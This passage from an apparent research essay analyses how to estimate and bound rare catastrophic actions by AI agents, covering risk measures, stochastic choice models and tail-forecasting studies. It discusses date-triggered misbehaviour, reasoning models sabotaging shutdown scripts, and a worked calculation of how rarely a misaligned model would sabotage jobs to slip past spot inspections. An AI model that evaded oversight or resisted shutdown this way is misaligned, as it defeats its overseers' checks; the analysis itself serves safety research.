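Such methods may well improve the worst few percent of answers. They are unlikely to have much direct effect on an output with a probability of one in a billion, because Chittepu and colleagues still estimate the distribution from sampled answers, which will almost never include that output.

### More draws than training had

An agent also runs far more often in deployment than in training. In a footnote, the Center observes that a model could behave catastrophically with a constant probability that is too low to show up in training but high enough to cause a catastrophe eventually. This can happen even if the model can't distinguish training from deployment. If the probability is one in a billion per run, ten million runs in training have a 1% chance of including a catastrophe, while ten billion runs in deployment have a 99.995% chance.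 Dependence between runs would lower the second figure, but only strong dependence would make it reassuring.

Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities is instead that they can rise a great deal when the inputs change. He imagines a model that always checks whether it is 2032 yet, behaves exactly as its developers want until it is, and then does something completely different. In 2032, the probability of bad behaviour might rise from negligible to close to 1, so the number of draws before then hardly matters.

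A listener asked why the probability on ordinary inputs should be any guide to such a change. Hilton admitted that adversarial training has the same problem. His partial answer was to study a deliberately broad distribution. For example, a tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 could randomise the name and other details in fake newspaper articles, hoping that a few would convince the model. This helps only if the tester thinks of the right kind of detail to vary, so I think changing inputs are a strong reason to worry about the tail but a weaker reason to trust any particular estimate of it.

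### Five measures of harm

People who accept all this still have to decide which number to limit. For example, agent X might do 1 unit of harm in 1% of its runs, while agent Y might do 10,000 units in one run per million. Neither does any harm in its other runs.

| Measure of harm per run | Agent X | Agent Y | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common run | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Expected harm | 0.01 | 0.01 | tie |
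| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 0 | Y |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | tie |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 | X |
| Worst case | 1 | 10,000 | X |

Neither the most common run nor the average distinguishes the agents. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether passengers would be happy to ride in a self-driving car knowing only that it doesn't crash on average.

A quantile is the level of harm that a given share of runs does not exceed. Y's disaster falls entirely within the 0.1% of runs that the 99.9% quantile leaves out, so making the disaster a million times worse would not change the quantile. Which agent ranks as safer also depends on what counts as one trial. Y ranks as safer when each run is a trial, but over a million runs the 99.9% quantile of *total* harm is about 10,300 units for X and 50,000 for Y, so X ranks as safer.

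Majumdar and Pavone want measures of risk to be subadditive, meaning that the risk of two activities together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Quantiles can violate this condition. A single run of Y has a 99.9% quantile of zero, but 1,001 runs together have a 99.9% quantile of 10,000. Banks used to assess market risk with quantiles, called "value at risk", until the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014.

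The Committee replaced them with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean harm in the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − α to 1

Here Q(q) is the q quantile. In the worst 0.1% of runs, X does 1 unit of harm every time, while Y does 10,000 units in one of every thousand of those runs, for a mean of 10. The result depends heavily on α, though. The worst 5% of runs contain all the harm either agent does, so CVaR at that level distinguishes them no better than the average does.

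*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares eleven language models by CVaR, the average harm on the worst 5% of prompts, using 901 socially sensitive prompts and three AI judges to score the harm in each answer. It concludes that averages hide large differences in the tail. Its figures only weakly support this, because ranking the models by average harm gives almost the same order as ranking them by CVaR. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both measures, change places.

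In the same figures, the worst 5% of prompts contribute about 19% of the total harm score for Llama 3.1 405B, the most harmful model, but about 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least harmful. If this pattern holds more widely, the tail accounts for a larger share of the remaining harm in safer models. However, the scores are not calibrated measures of real-world harm, and they show a tail across different prompts, which is little evidence about repeated runs of the same prompt.

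Finally, comparing worst cases takes no account of probability. It would still favour X if Y's disaster had a chance of one in a trillion. At the stated odds, though, there is a practical reason to prefer X. A thousand test runs will almost certainly expose X's fault, which its owner can then fix, but they will almost certainly miss Y's.

### What "bounding the tail" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different standards. Write p(x) for the per-query risk on input x. From the strongest to the weakest, they are:

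1. No harmful output is possible: p(x) = 0 for every input.
2. Per-query risk stays below a limit on every input: p(x) ≤ ε.
3. Aggregate risk over a deployment stays below a limit: the probability of at least one harmful run is at most δ.
4. Expected harm over a deployment stays within a budget B.

With plain softmax sampling, a model can't meet the first standard for any harmful output it can express in tokens. Engineers can sometimes meet it by other means. If the log-clearing agent has no permission to touch the database and can't obtain that permission, no sequence of tokens will delete the database.

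The second standard implies a version of the third, because the aggregate risk of n runs is at most n × ε. To keep the risk over a billion runs below 1%, a developer would need a per-query limit of about 10^-11. The third standard doesn't imply the second, because an agent could misbehave every time it received one particular query and still meet a 1% aggregate limit if there was only a one-in-200 chance that anyone would send that query. If somebody then published the query, the one-in-200 estimate would no longer hold. Eshra and colleagues similarly note that their estimates describe a model together with a particular distribution of prompts and do not measure how common the behaviour is in deployment.

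The budget in the fourth standard allows trade-offs between frequent small harms and rare large ones, so X and Y always use up the same amount of it. It still gives some protection against disasters because, by Markov's inequality, the probability that total harm reaches h is at most B/h, where B is the budget. A budget of 100 units therefore keeps the chance of a 10,000-unit loss to 1% or less, but a budget of 10,000 units, which either agent would need for a million runs, gives no protection against such a loss. Conversely, a limit on aggregate risk implies a limit on expected harm only if the harm a deployment can do is capped.

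The fourth standard is expected utility with the sign reversed, but its utilities belong to the person judging the agent, and its probabilities come from the agent's whole policy. A representative utility function provides neither, because it describes what the *agent* usually pursues. One can therefore accept expected utility theory completely and still think a safety analysis has to estimate the tail.

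### Different reasons for assuming the worst

The right standard depends on why one is worried. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris argues that people often conflate several reasons for assuming the worst case, even though each calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

In some situations, something is optimising against you. If a misaligned AI is looking for a harmful action that its ten human reviewers will miss, the rarity of such actions doesn't make the reviewers safe, because the AI is searching for exactly those. In other situations, a process with no harmful aim selects from a set that happens to contain many bad options. Shlegeris puts the training of neural networks in this second group. Training doesn't select for models that will kill their developers, so the important question is how common such models are among those it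 might produce, not just whether any exist.

The same distinction applies to sampled runs. When software draws an output at random from a policy, nobody is choosing the bad ones, so a limit on aggregate risk is a sensible standard. An attacker who chooses the inputs will look for the most dangerous one, so the limit has to hold on every input. The risk from a deceptive model that chooses when to misbehave is harder still to bound, because its behaviour in testing may not reveal how likely it is to misbehave in deployment.

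Other reasons concern where to direct effort, and do not imply that the worst is likely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that is secure under this assumption will also work in easier conditions. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may still work on unusually bad scenarios if extra work would make the most difference there. It can also be worth preventing many individually improbable failures, since a hundred independent ones, each with a 0.1% chance, give a 9.5% chance of at least one. None of these reasons is evidence that a particular agent has a dangerous tail, so anyone who relies on them in a safety case should say so.

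### The car that never leaves the garage

The main objection to worst-case standards is that they are impossible to meet or would rule out useful systems. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly worried that an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort predicting and preventing disasters, and neglect its actual task.

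Christiano's framework also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, which Shah considers a strong assumption. If a judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, no policy could pass, because some environment will produce a catastrophe however the agent acts. Christiano avoids this by counting a run as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that we could fairly expect it to handle. Shah suspects that this reduces the promise to avoiding catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen. That seems a reasonable standard, but it is weaker than "never" suggests.

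Redwood Research tried to train a model that would almost never fail at a deliberately small task, as Daniel Ziegler explains in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The researchers treated new injuries to characters as a stand-in for catastrophe, and hoped adversarial training would stop the model from ever adding one. Even for this small task, that standard covers every possible three-sentence opening, including those an attacker writes to cause a failure.

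Defenders of a tail bound can reply that a limit on probability is enough, without a worst-case guarantee. Such a limit allows someone to drive the car if crashes are rare enough. In the log-clearing example, if the engineer ruled out any possibility of deletion, she couldn't let the agent use the server unless she could lock the database. If she accepted a total risk of 1%, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the database on each run could do about 10,000 jobs. For a million jobs, the per-run risk would have to be about one in 100 million.

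Anyone who sets a limit on harm still needs to measure usefulness separately, because a model can meet any limit by refusing everything. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that some of their low harm scores may reflect refusals. The results of Chittepu and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce the more common harms without giving up much helpfulness, but this may not hold for harms as rare as one in a billion.

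The reply is also less of a concession when there is an attacker. If someone can send the same request a million times, a 1% limit again requires a per-query risk of about one in 100 million, this time on whichever input the attacker chooses. The more attempts the attacker can make, the closer the probability limit comes to the worst-case guarantee it was supposed to replace.

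## The case for modelling the variation between runs

Developers who want to limit an agent to one bad run in 100 million need to know how often it goes wrong, and counting bad runs is a very slow way to find out. Some researchers therefore start by asking why runs differ. One agent might delete a database once in a million runs because of random noise, while another might want the database gone in one run out of a million. Counting deletions would not tell them apart, but they would probably behave quite differently if the database became more valuable or if deleting it took five steps instead of one.

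### Why one utility function can't produce a rare choice

Suppose an agent takes action a with probability π(a), and the result has utility u(a). The expected utility of its policy is

EU(π) = Σ π(a) u(a)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. This is linear in the probabilities, so moving a small probability ε from action b to action a changes the total by ε × (u(a) − u(b)). A strict maximiser can therefore mix only among actions that tie for best. One deletion per million runs costs the log-clearing agent only a millionth of the difference in utility between a clean job and a lost database, but a strict maximiser would not give up even that for nothing.

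A tie is a poor explanation of a rare harmful act, because a slight increase in the value of either option would make the agent choose that option every time. A tie also doesn't explain why deletions are rare, because if two actions are equally good, so are a fifty-fifty mix and a million-to-one mix of them.

Economists have a similar problem with people, who often choose differently when they face the same choice again. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 71% of participants changed their answer when the same choice between gambles came up several times in a row, and 90% did so when the repeats were further apart. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger et al., 2018) divides the explanations for such changes into fluctuating preferences, mistakes and deliberate randomising. All three have counterparts in AI agents, and they affect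 the tail differently.

### Noise and slips

Thurstone's random utility model adds normally distributed noise to fixed utilities. The other well-known version comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce:

P(a) = exp(u(a)/β) / Σ exp(u(b)/β)

Here β sets the amount of noise. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) notes that independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail) produces the same probabilities. The formula is also the softmax function used in language-model sampling, with utilities in place of logits and β in place of the temperature.

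Under Luce's rule, the ratio between two actions' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available, so a rare action can become much more likely when a common one is ruled out. Suppose the log-clearing agent does the job properly in 99.9% of runs, does nothing in just under 0.1%, and deletes the database once in a million. If a permissions error then makes the proper job impossible, the agent must still be 999 times as likely to do nothing as to delete the database, so the chance of deletion rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. In the virtual-machine incident that OpenAI described, the agent went wrong after it failed to find the machines it was supposed to delete. One incident can't confirm Luce's rule, but it is a good reason to test what an agent does when it can't do a task in the usual way.

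Tremble models add no noise to the utilities but assume that the agent sometimes chooses an action by mistake. The game theorist Reinhard Selten analysed players who make every available move with some small probability by mistake. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, allowed for errors when they compared theories of how people choose between gambles, with a method that also uses the choices that a theory fails to predict. In the simplest tremble model, the agent takes its best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all n actions, so each bad action has probability ε/n.

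In the tremble model, how much the agent dislikes an action has no effect on the probability of taking it by mistake. Suppose a bad action starts at one in a million under all three models, and the agent then comes to dislike it twice as much relative to its usual action. The probability falls to about 10^-21 in Thurstone's model and about 10^-12 in Luce's, but stays at one in a million in the tremble model. Teaching the agent to value the database more would therefore help a great deal if its errors came from noisy valuations, but not at all if they came from slips. The mishandled variable that wiped a user's home directory looks more like a slip.

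Fudenberg and colleagues also discuss models in which avoiding errors takes effort, so an agent is more careful where a mistake would be worse. A neural network would have to learn this care in training, which has little direct effect on disasters that never occur during it. The idea is therefore more reassuring about common, moderately bad mistakes than about rare, terrible ones.

### Randomising on purpose

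People may also choose randomly because they prefer a mixture of options to any single option in it, an idea that goes back to Machina's (1985) *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*. Such preferences violate the independence condition of expected utility theory. In a version developed by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, an agent has several utility functions and judges each gamble by whichever function values it least. As a simplified example, suppose action a scores 10 on one function and 0 on the other, while action b scores 0 and 10. Each action's worst score is 0, but a coin toss between them averages 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the coin toss.

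Hedging of this kind would seldom produce million-to-one odds. Suppose option a scores 1 on the first function and 0 on the second. For the best mix to include option b only once in a million choices, b would have to score 0 on the first function and about a million on the second. It is hard to see why a log-clearing agent would value deleting the database in that way.

The theory is at least testable. In random utility models, removing one option never makes the remaining ones less likely to be chosen. A deliberate randomiser must sometimes break this rule, because it chooses some options only as a hedge alongside another and has no reason to choose them once that other option is removed. Testers could look for this in an AI model by running the same task with and without one of the options.

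On balance, the evidence from people suggests that their choices vary more from noise than from deliberate mixing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do cite an experiment in which people gave different answers to a question they knew would be asked three times in a row, and most of them later said they had done so deliberately. But Adeney tested this more strictly with 900 people. They could mix two gambles in any proportion, and later they could mix one of those gambles with the mixture they had made. Anyone who had wanted that mixture should now put all the weight on it, whereas someone with a noisy preference for one gamble should again lean towards that gamble. Between 75% and 80% of the genuine mixtures fitted noisy choice, and less than 15% of observations fitted deliberate mixing. The test somewhat favoured noisy choice, since about half of all possible pairs of answers would count as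 noisy choice and only a narrow range as deliberate mixing. Even so, noisy choice fitted significantly more often than it would have if people had picked their mixtures at random.

An agent with a perfectly ordinary utility function can also gain from randomising if it cares about many runs at once. Suppose a misaligned model wants to sabotage at least one of 1,000 identical jobs without inspectors noticing any sabotage. The copies of the model can't communicate, and inspectors catch each act of sabotage with probability 10%. If every copy commits sabotage with probability q, the model gets its way with probability

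(1 − 0.1q)^1000 − (1 − q)^1000

The first term is the chance that inspectors catch nothing, and the second removes the cases in which there was nothing to catch. The model would almost certainly fail if it sabotaged every job, and would achieve nothing if it sabotaged none. The best rate is about 0.26%, which succeeds around 70% of the time. The result about ties doesn't apply here, because success across the whole set of runs is not linear in q. Nearly every run would look harmless, but the rare sabotaged runs would serve the model's one consistent goal. Anthropic tested for much the same skill when it checked whether Claude Opus 4 could commit sabotage rarely enough to slip past spot checks.

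### Missing preferences

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes using random choice to make agents safer. It defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent can lack a preference because it ranks the two options equally (indifference) or because it doesn't rank them at all (a *preferential gap*). Improving one option slightly can distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent agent will then always choose the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still choose at random. Gaps violate completeness, so no single utility function can represent the preferences of an agent that has them.

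The aim is an agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown, but with clear preferences among courses of action that last equally long. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid mazes that contained coins and a button to delay shutdown. Each agent went through the same maze many times but couldn't tell the attempts apart, and a coin earned less reward the more often the agent had already chosen an attempt of that length. Since the agent couldn't keep count, its best policy was to choose the length at random. Agents trained with a conventional reward pressed the button almost every time, while those trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time and went for the best coin available whether or not they pressed it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues later got similar results with deep reinforcement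 learning, again in grid mazes.

Thornley and colleagues think an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs will not resist shutdown, even occasionally. In the real world, they argue, neither resisting nor complying guarantees a particular shutdown time. Resisting only changes the probabilities of different shutdown times, and it has a downside for the agent. They compare the agent to a customer who has no favourite ice-cream flavour, lets a wheel decide, and would never pay to bias the wheel.

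This argument requires the agent to avoid the worse option every time. Thornley and colleagues want the probability of some actions to fall to zero, and they point out that applying softmax to an agent's estimates of how good each action is would never achieve this. A language model that samples with plain softmax has the same problem. Under their definition of preference, neither the log-clearing agent nor an agent that tosses a coin has a preference between deleting the database and keeping it, although the coin-tossing agent is 500,000 times as dangerous. A gap in an agent's preferences doesn't predict how often it will pick either option, so this account needs a separate estimate of the tail.

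### A utility function that fits any policy

The single utility function has a formal rescue, which is to let the agent value randomness itself. The *entropy* of a policy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

is zero if the agent always does the same thing and largest if all its actions are equally likely. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility plus β times entropy:

Σ π(a) u(a) + β H(π)

At the maximum, it can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so the marginal value of probability must be the same for every action:

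u(a) − β log π(a) − β = constant

Solving for π(a), and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) = exp(u(a)/β) / Σ exp(u(b)/β)

This is Luce's rule again. The agent accepts slightly lower utility in exchange for slightly more randomness, so it can now occasionally take a bad action that it values less than its usual one.

The derivation also works backwards. Any policy π that gives every action a nonzero probability maximises expected utility plus entropy if we define the utility function as u(a) = β log π(a) + constant. This is true of a cautious agent, a reckless one, or one that acts entirely at random, so it is no evidence that the agent pursues anything.

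The drawback of this rescue is that the utility function only restates the probabilities. If β is 1 and the usual action has a utility of about 0, a one-in-a-million deletion has a utility of −13.8 and a one-in-a-billion deletion has a utility of −20.7. The engineer can find out which figure is right only by measuring how often the agent deletes databases, and even a lot of measuring might not settle it. Fudenberg and colleagues repeat an old observation by the economist Daniel McFadden that data can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, which here means that data can't distinguish a utility of minus infinity from one of −20.7.

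The function rules out more behaviour if the same utilities have to fit the agent's choices from different sets of options. For example, the conditions that Fudenberg and colleagues derive imply that if the agent is more likely to choose one action than another from one set, the same must be true in every set that contains both. An analyst could also fix the utilities in advance. Suppose the log-clearing agent shares its company's values, so a clean job is worth $10, doing nothing is worth $0 and losing the database costs $50 million. To get one deletion in a million from Luce's rule, β has to be about $3.8 million. But with that much noise a gain of $10 hardly matters, and the agent would choose to do nothing about as often as it chose to do the job. An agent that nearly always does the job and deletes the database once in a million runs therefore can't have both the company's values and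 one fixed level of Luce-type noise.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes modern reinforcement-learning methods for language models as variants of one problem, in which a model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty, and rescales the results. To turn a one-in-a-thousand output into a one-in-a-billion output, its reward must be about 13.8β below that of ordinary outputs. Any output that the reference model could produce keeps some probability unless its reward is minus infinity. In practice, the probabilities of rare outputs may be far from this ideal, because training rarely samples them.

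### One policy, several goals

In a mixture, each run looks like the work of one of several agents with different goals. Suppose 99.9% of runs fit goal A and 0.1% fit goal B. Under goal A, action a has a utility of 1 and action b has a utility of 0. The reverse is true under goal B. Averaged over all runs, the utility is 0.999 for a and 0.001 for b. An agent that maximised this average would never take b, but the actual policy takes it in about 1,000 of every million runs.

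The average is also arbitrary, because a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying all of goal B's utilities by 1,000 does not change how the agent behaves in B's runs. But it raises the average utility of b to 1, just above a's 0.999, so an agent that maximised the new average would take b every time. A compromise that ranks second for both goals may even have the highest average, although the policy would never choose it.

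Variation between runs matters most when harm takes several steps. In the earlier example of a five-step data theft, an agent that took each step by accident once in a thousand opportunities completed the theft with probability 10^-15. Now suppose that a second agent has a goal that favours the theft in one run in a thousand, and that in those runs it completes each step nine times in ten. It completes the theft in about 590 of every million runs. At any single step, both agents make roughly one bad choice in a thousand, so to tell them apart an analyst would have to check whether the bad choices cluster in the same runs.

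The best argument for modelling the variation is that a representative utility function leaves out goal B. A count of bad runs would include B's runs, but it wouldn't show that they had a common purpose, which matters for predicting what the agent would do with more time or better tools.

### Is AI failure a "hot mess"?

How much of the misbehaviour of real models varies from run to run? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by splitting a model's error on each question into two parts:

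error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about AI safety. The team generally took at least 30 samples per question.

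Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder questions need longer reasoning. When the team divided the answers to each question at the median length, the longer ones were substantially more incoherent and about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function. Extra size reduced bias much faster than variance, so it helped the networks learn the objective more than it helped them pursue it consistently.

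Hägele and colleagues predict from this that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and that it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, a representative utility function could describe a capable model's goals without accounting for most of its failures.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the prediction. First, the main tasks had correct answers, and the researchers saw no serious flaw in what training rewarded. They expect that consistent error could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Second, a policy can vary a lot between runs and still pursue a goal in each one. A policy that determinedly pursued one goal in half its runs and an incompatible goal in the other half would have high variance, but its failures would not look like accidents.

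The proposed remedy of averaging several answers also has a limit. It reduced o4-mini's variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, it is impractical for actions that can't be undone. If an agent deletes a database while clearing a server, further attempts won't restore it.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to the incoherence measure. They show that on multiple-choice questions, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, whereas one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. The first model scores 1 because its usual answer is right, so all its error counts as variance.

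The score can therefore rise because a model improves. Suppose a weak model always gets 50 of 100 questions wrong in the same way, and misses each of the other 50 in 10% of its attempts. About 9% of its errors are departures from its usual answer. A stronger model is always wrong on only 5 questions, and misses each of the other 95 in 5% of its attempts. It departs from its usual answers slightly less often, but those departures make up 49% of its errors, so its incoherence score is about five times as high.

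Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison across model sizes with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three open families. This seriously weakens the claim that scale makes models less coherent. Hägele and colleagues did say that their measure is a share of the remaining error and can rise while the error falls, so it still suits the question they asked. The objection applies less to their finding about long reasoning, because the longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate.

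### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly coherent agent can give conflicting answers if the question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care about the answer. Their example of ambiguity is an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. This resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. Different runs had apparently interpreted the same unclear instructions differently.

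The exchange rate that one experiment implied between American and Japanese lives may reflect indifference rather than a preference. A model with no preference still has to answer a forced choice, and a weak association with a country's name may decide its answer. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This casts real doubt on the exchange rate, but less on rankings that the models gave consistently.

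These explanations lead to different remedies. Clearer instructions should remove variation that comes from ambiguity, and a small reward or penalty should settle a choice the agent is indifferent to. Neither would do much about a slip or a hidden second goal.

To rule out both explanations as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had high stakes or an obviously good answer, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. Models answered in their own words, so they could point out an ambiguity or express indifference. The researchers put each question to each model 20 times, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

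Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of questions. By this measure, most of these models' answers to clear, important questions are very consistent, which supports the view that a few stable values explain most of what they do.

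Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples were far less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and it described itself as five incompatible characters when asked who it was. Another model, trained on details that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself. Some of these models had also become worse at arithmetic, which may explain part of their inconsistency, but others had lost no measurable ability. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for a misaligned AI. Readers can't tell from a published rate of misaligned answers whether the model has one bad goal that it sometimes expresses or switches between characters from run to run.

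Twenty samples per question can't rule out rare variation, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of not appearing in 20 samples. A model that contradicted its usual position 1% of the time on all 175 questions would still be expected to show a single position on about 82% of them. It would average about 1.04 positions per question, slightly fewer than the frontier models did. The results are therefore compatible with a 1% rate of contradictory answers, which is 10,000 times the rate at which the log-clearing agent deletes the database.

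## Do common choices predict rare ones?

Neither twenty nor twenty thousand samples per question will reveal a choice that an agent makes once in a million runs. Estimating its probability requires extrapolating from choices the agent makes often. If utilities fitted to those choices show how much the agent values each outcome, they might also show how rarely it would choose one it values very little. That calculation also requires a rule for converting a difference in utility into a probability, and common choices are poor evidence about which rule is right.

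### One set of choices, two estimates of the tail

Suppose an agent picks a bad option over a good one in 1% of runs, and call the gap in utility between them d. One analyst assumes logistic noise, as in Luce's rule, and another assumes normal noise, as in Thurstone's model:

logistic: P(bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(d/β))

normal: P(bad) = Φ(−d/s)

Here β and s set the amount of noise. Both formulas can match the 1% exactly, the logistic when d/β is about 4.60 and the normal when d/s is about 2.33. The analysts then keep those noise levels and predict how often the agent would pick options closer to the good one in utility, or further below it.

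| Utility gap | Logistic noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Half of d | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| d | 1% | 1% |
| 2d | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 1.6 × 10^-6 |
| 3d | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.5 × 10^-12 |

Over a million runs with a gap of 2d, the analyst who assumed logistic noise expects about 100 bad choices, while the one who assumed normal noise expects one or two. At 3d, their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 700,000. Under logistic noise, each additional d divides the odds of a bad choice by 99. Under normal noise, each additional d divides the odds by more than the one before, because the tail of a normal curve shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−x²/2), where x is the gap in units of s.

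Ordinary choice data hardly distinguish the two models. Answers about a single pair can't distinguish them, because either formula can match any percentage with a suitable gap in utility. Answers about three options help slightly. If the agent picks B over A 10% of the time and C over B 10% of the time, logistic noise implies that it picks C over A in 1.2% of runs, and normal noise implies 0.5%. Telling those figures apart would take well over a thousand answers about A and C, plus very precise estimates for the other two pairs. Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utilities to 500 outcomes, mostly collected twenty answers per pair.

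A large study that pooled thousands of pairs might find that one curve fits better, but only over the range of probabilities it observed. The curve that fits best between 1% and 99% may not fit at one in a million.

Neither formula allows for slips or a hidden second goal, either of which would keep the rate at 1% however wide the gap became. The same observation therefore fits estimates for a gap of 3d that range from one in a hundred to about one in 670 billion. The utilities rank the options, but the tail estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about noise.

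### Forecasting the riskiest queries

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can directly compute the probability of a short answer fixed in advance, without assuming a noise model, even when that probability is far too small to show up in sampling. Jones and colleagues used this method to test whether a small set of queries can predict the riskiest ones in a much larger set. They extrapolated across queries and did not use utilities, but they also had to infer rare cases from common ones.

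The team chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing generated 100,000 queries meant to elicit harmful information. The team then computed the probability that each query would make the model under test give one particular harmful answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In each trial, they treated 100 to 1,000 queries as a test before release and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, then compared their forecast with the results from the deployment queries.

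Both of their forecasting methods start by converting each query's probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and keeps very small probabilities distinguishable from one another. The *log-normal method* assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the test. Every query counts equally, so the curve's estimate for the worst queries depends mostly on the nearly harmless majority.

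The *Gumbel-tail method* ignores everything except the ten highest scores. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for a broad class of distributions the logarithm of this share falls in roughly a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten points and extend it to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n exceeds:

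ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose one test query in a hundred scores above −2.5 (a probability of about 5 in a million) and one in a thousand scores above −2.0 (about 0.06%). On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the highest score. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then score about −1.5, a probability of 1.1%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about −1.0, or 6.6%. The developer would be warned even though no test query was likely to produce the harmful answer.

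On a plot of log S against the score, a bell curve bends downwards while the Gumbel-tail forecast stays straight. Normal and logistic noise differ in the same way. But the two forecasting methods also use different data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the curve's shape from the effect of ignoring the safe majority.

| What the forecast estimates | Log-normal | Gumbel-tail |
|---|---|---|
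| Riskiest query: share of forecasts that were too low | 72% | 34% |
| Riskiest query: average log error | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| How often risky queries occur: average log error | 3.3–4.0 | about 0.8 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries: average log error | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| How often system prompts cause misaligned actions: average log error | 4.10 | 1.05 |

When the team forecast how often a query would have a high chance of eliciting a key word from the harmful answer, the log-normal method was typically wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000, and the Gumbel-tail method by a factor of about six. Extra data of the common kind made the log-normal forecasts worse. Their log error (where 1 means wrong by a factor of ten) rose from 3.31 with 100 test queries to 4.04 with 1,000, while the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Averaging forecasts from many test sets halved the Gumbel-tail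 error but barely changed the log-normal error, so bad luck in the choice of queries can't have been the log-normal method's main problem.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts for the riskiest query had an average log error of 1.7, equivalent to missing by a factor of about 50. But 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority with much larger errors must account for much of that average.

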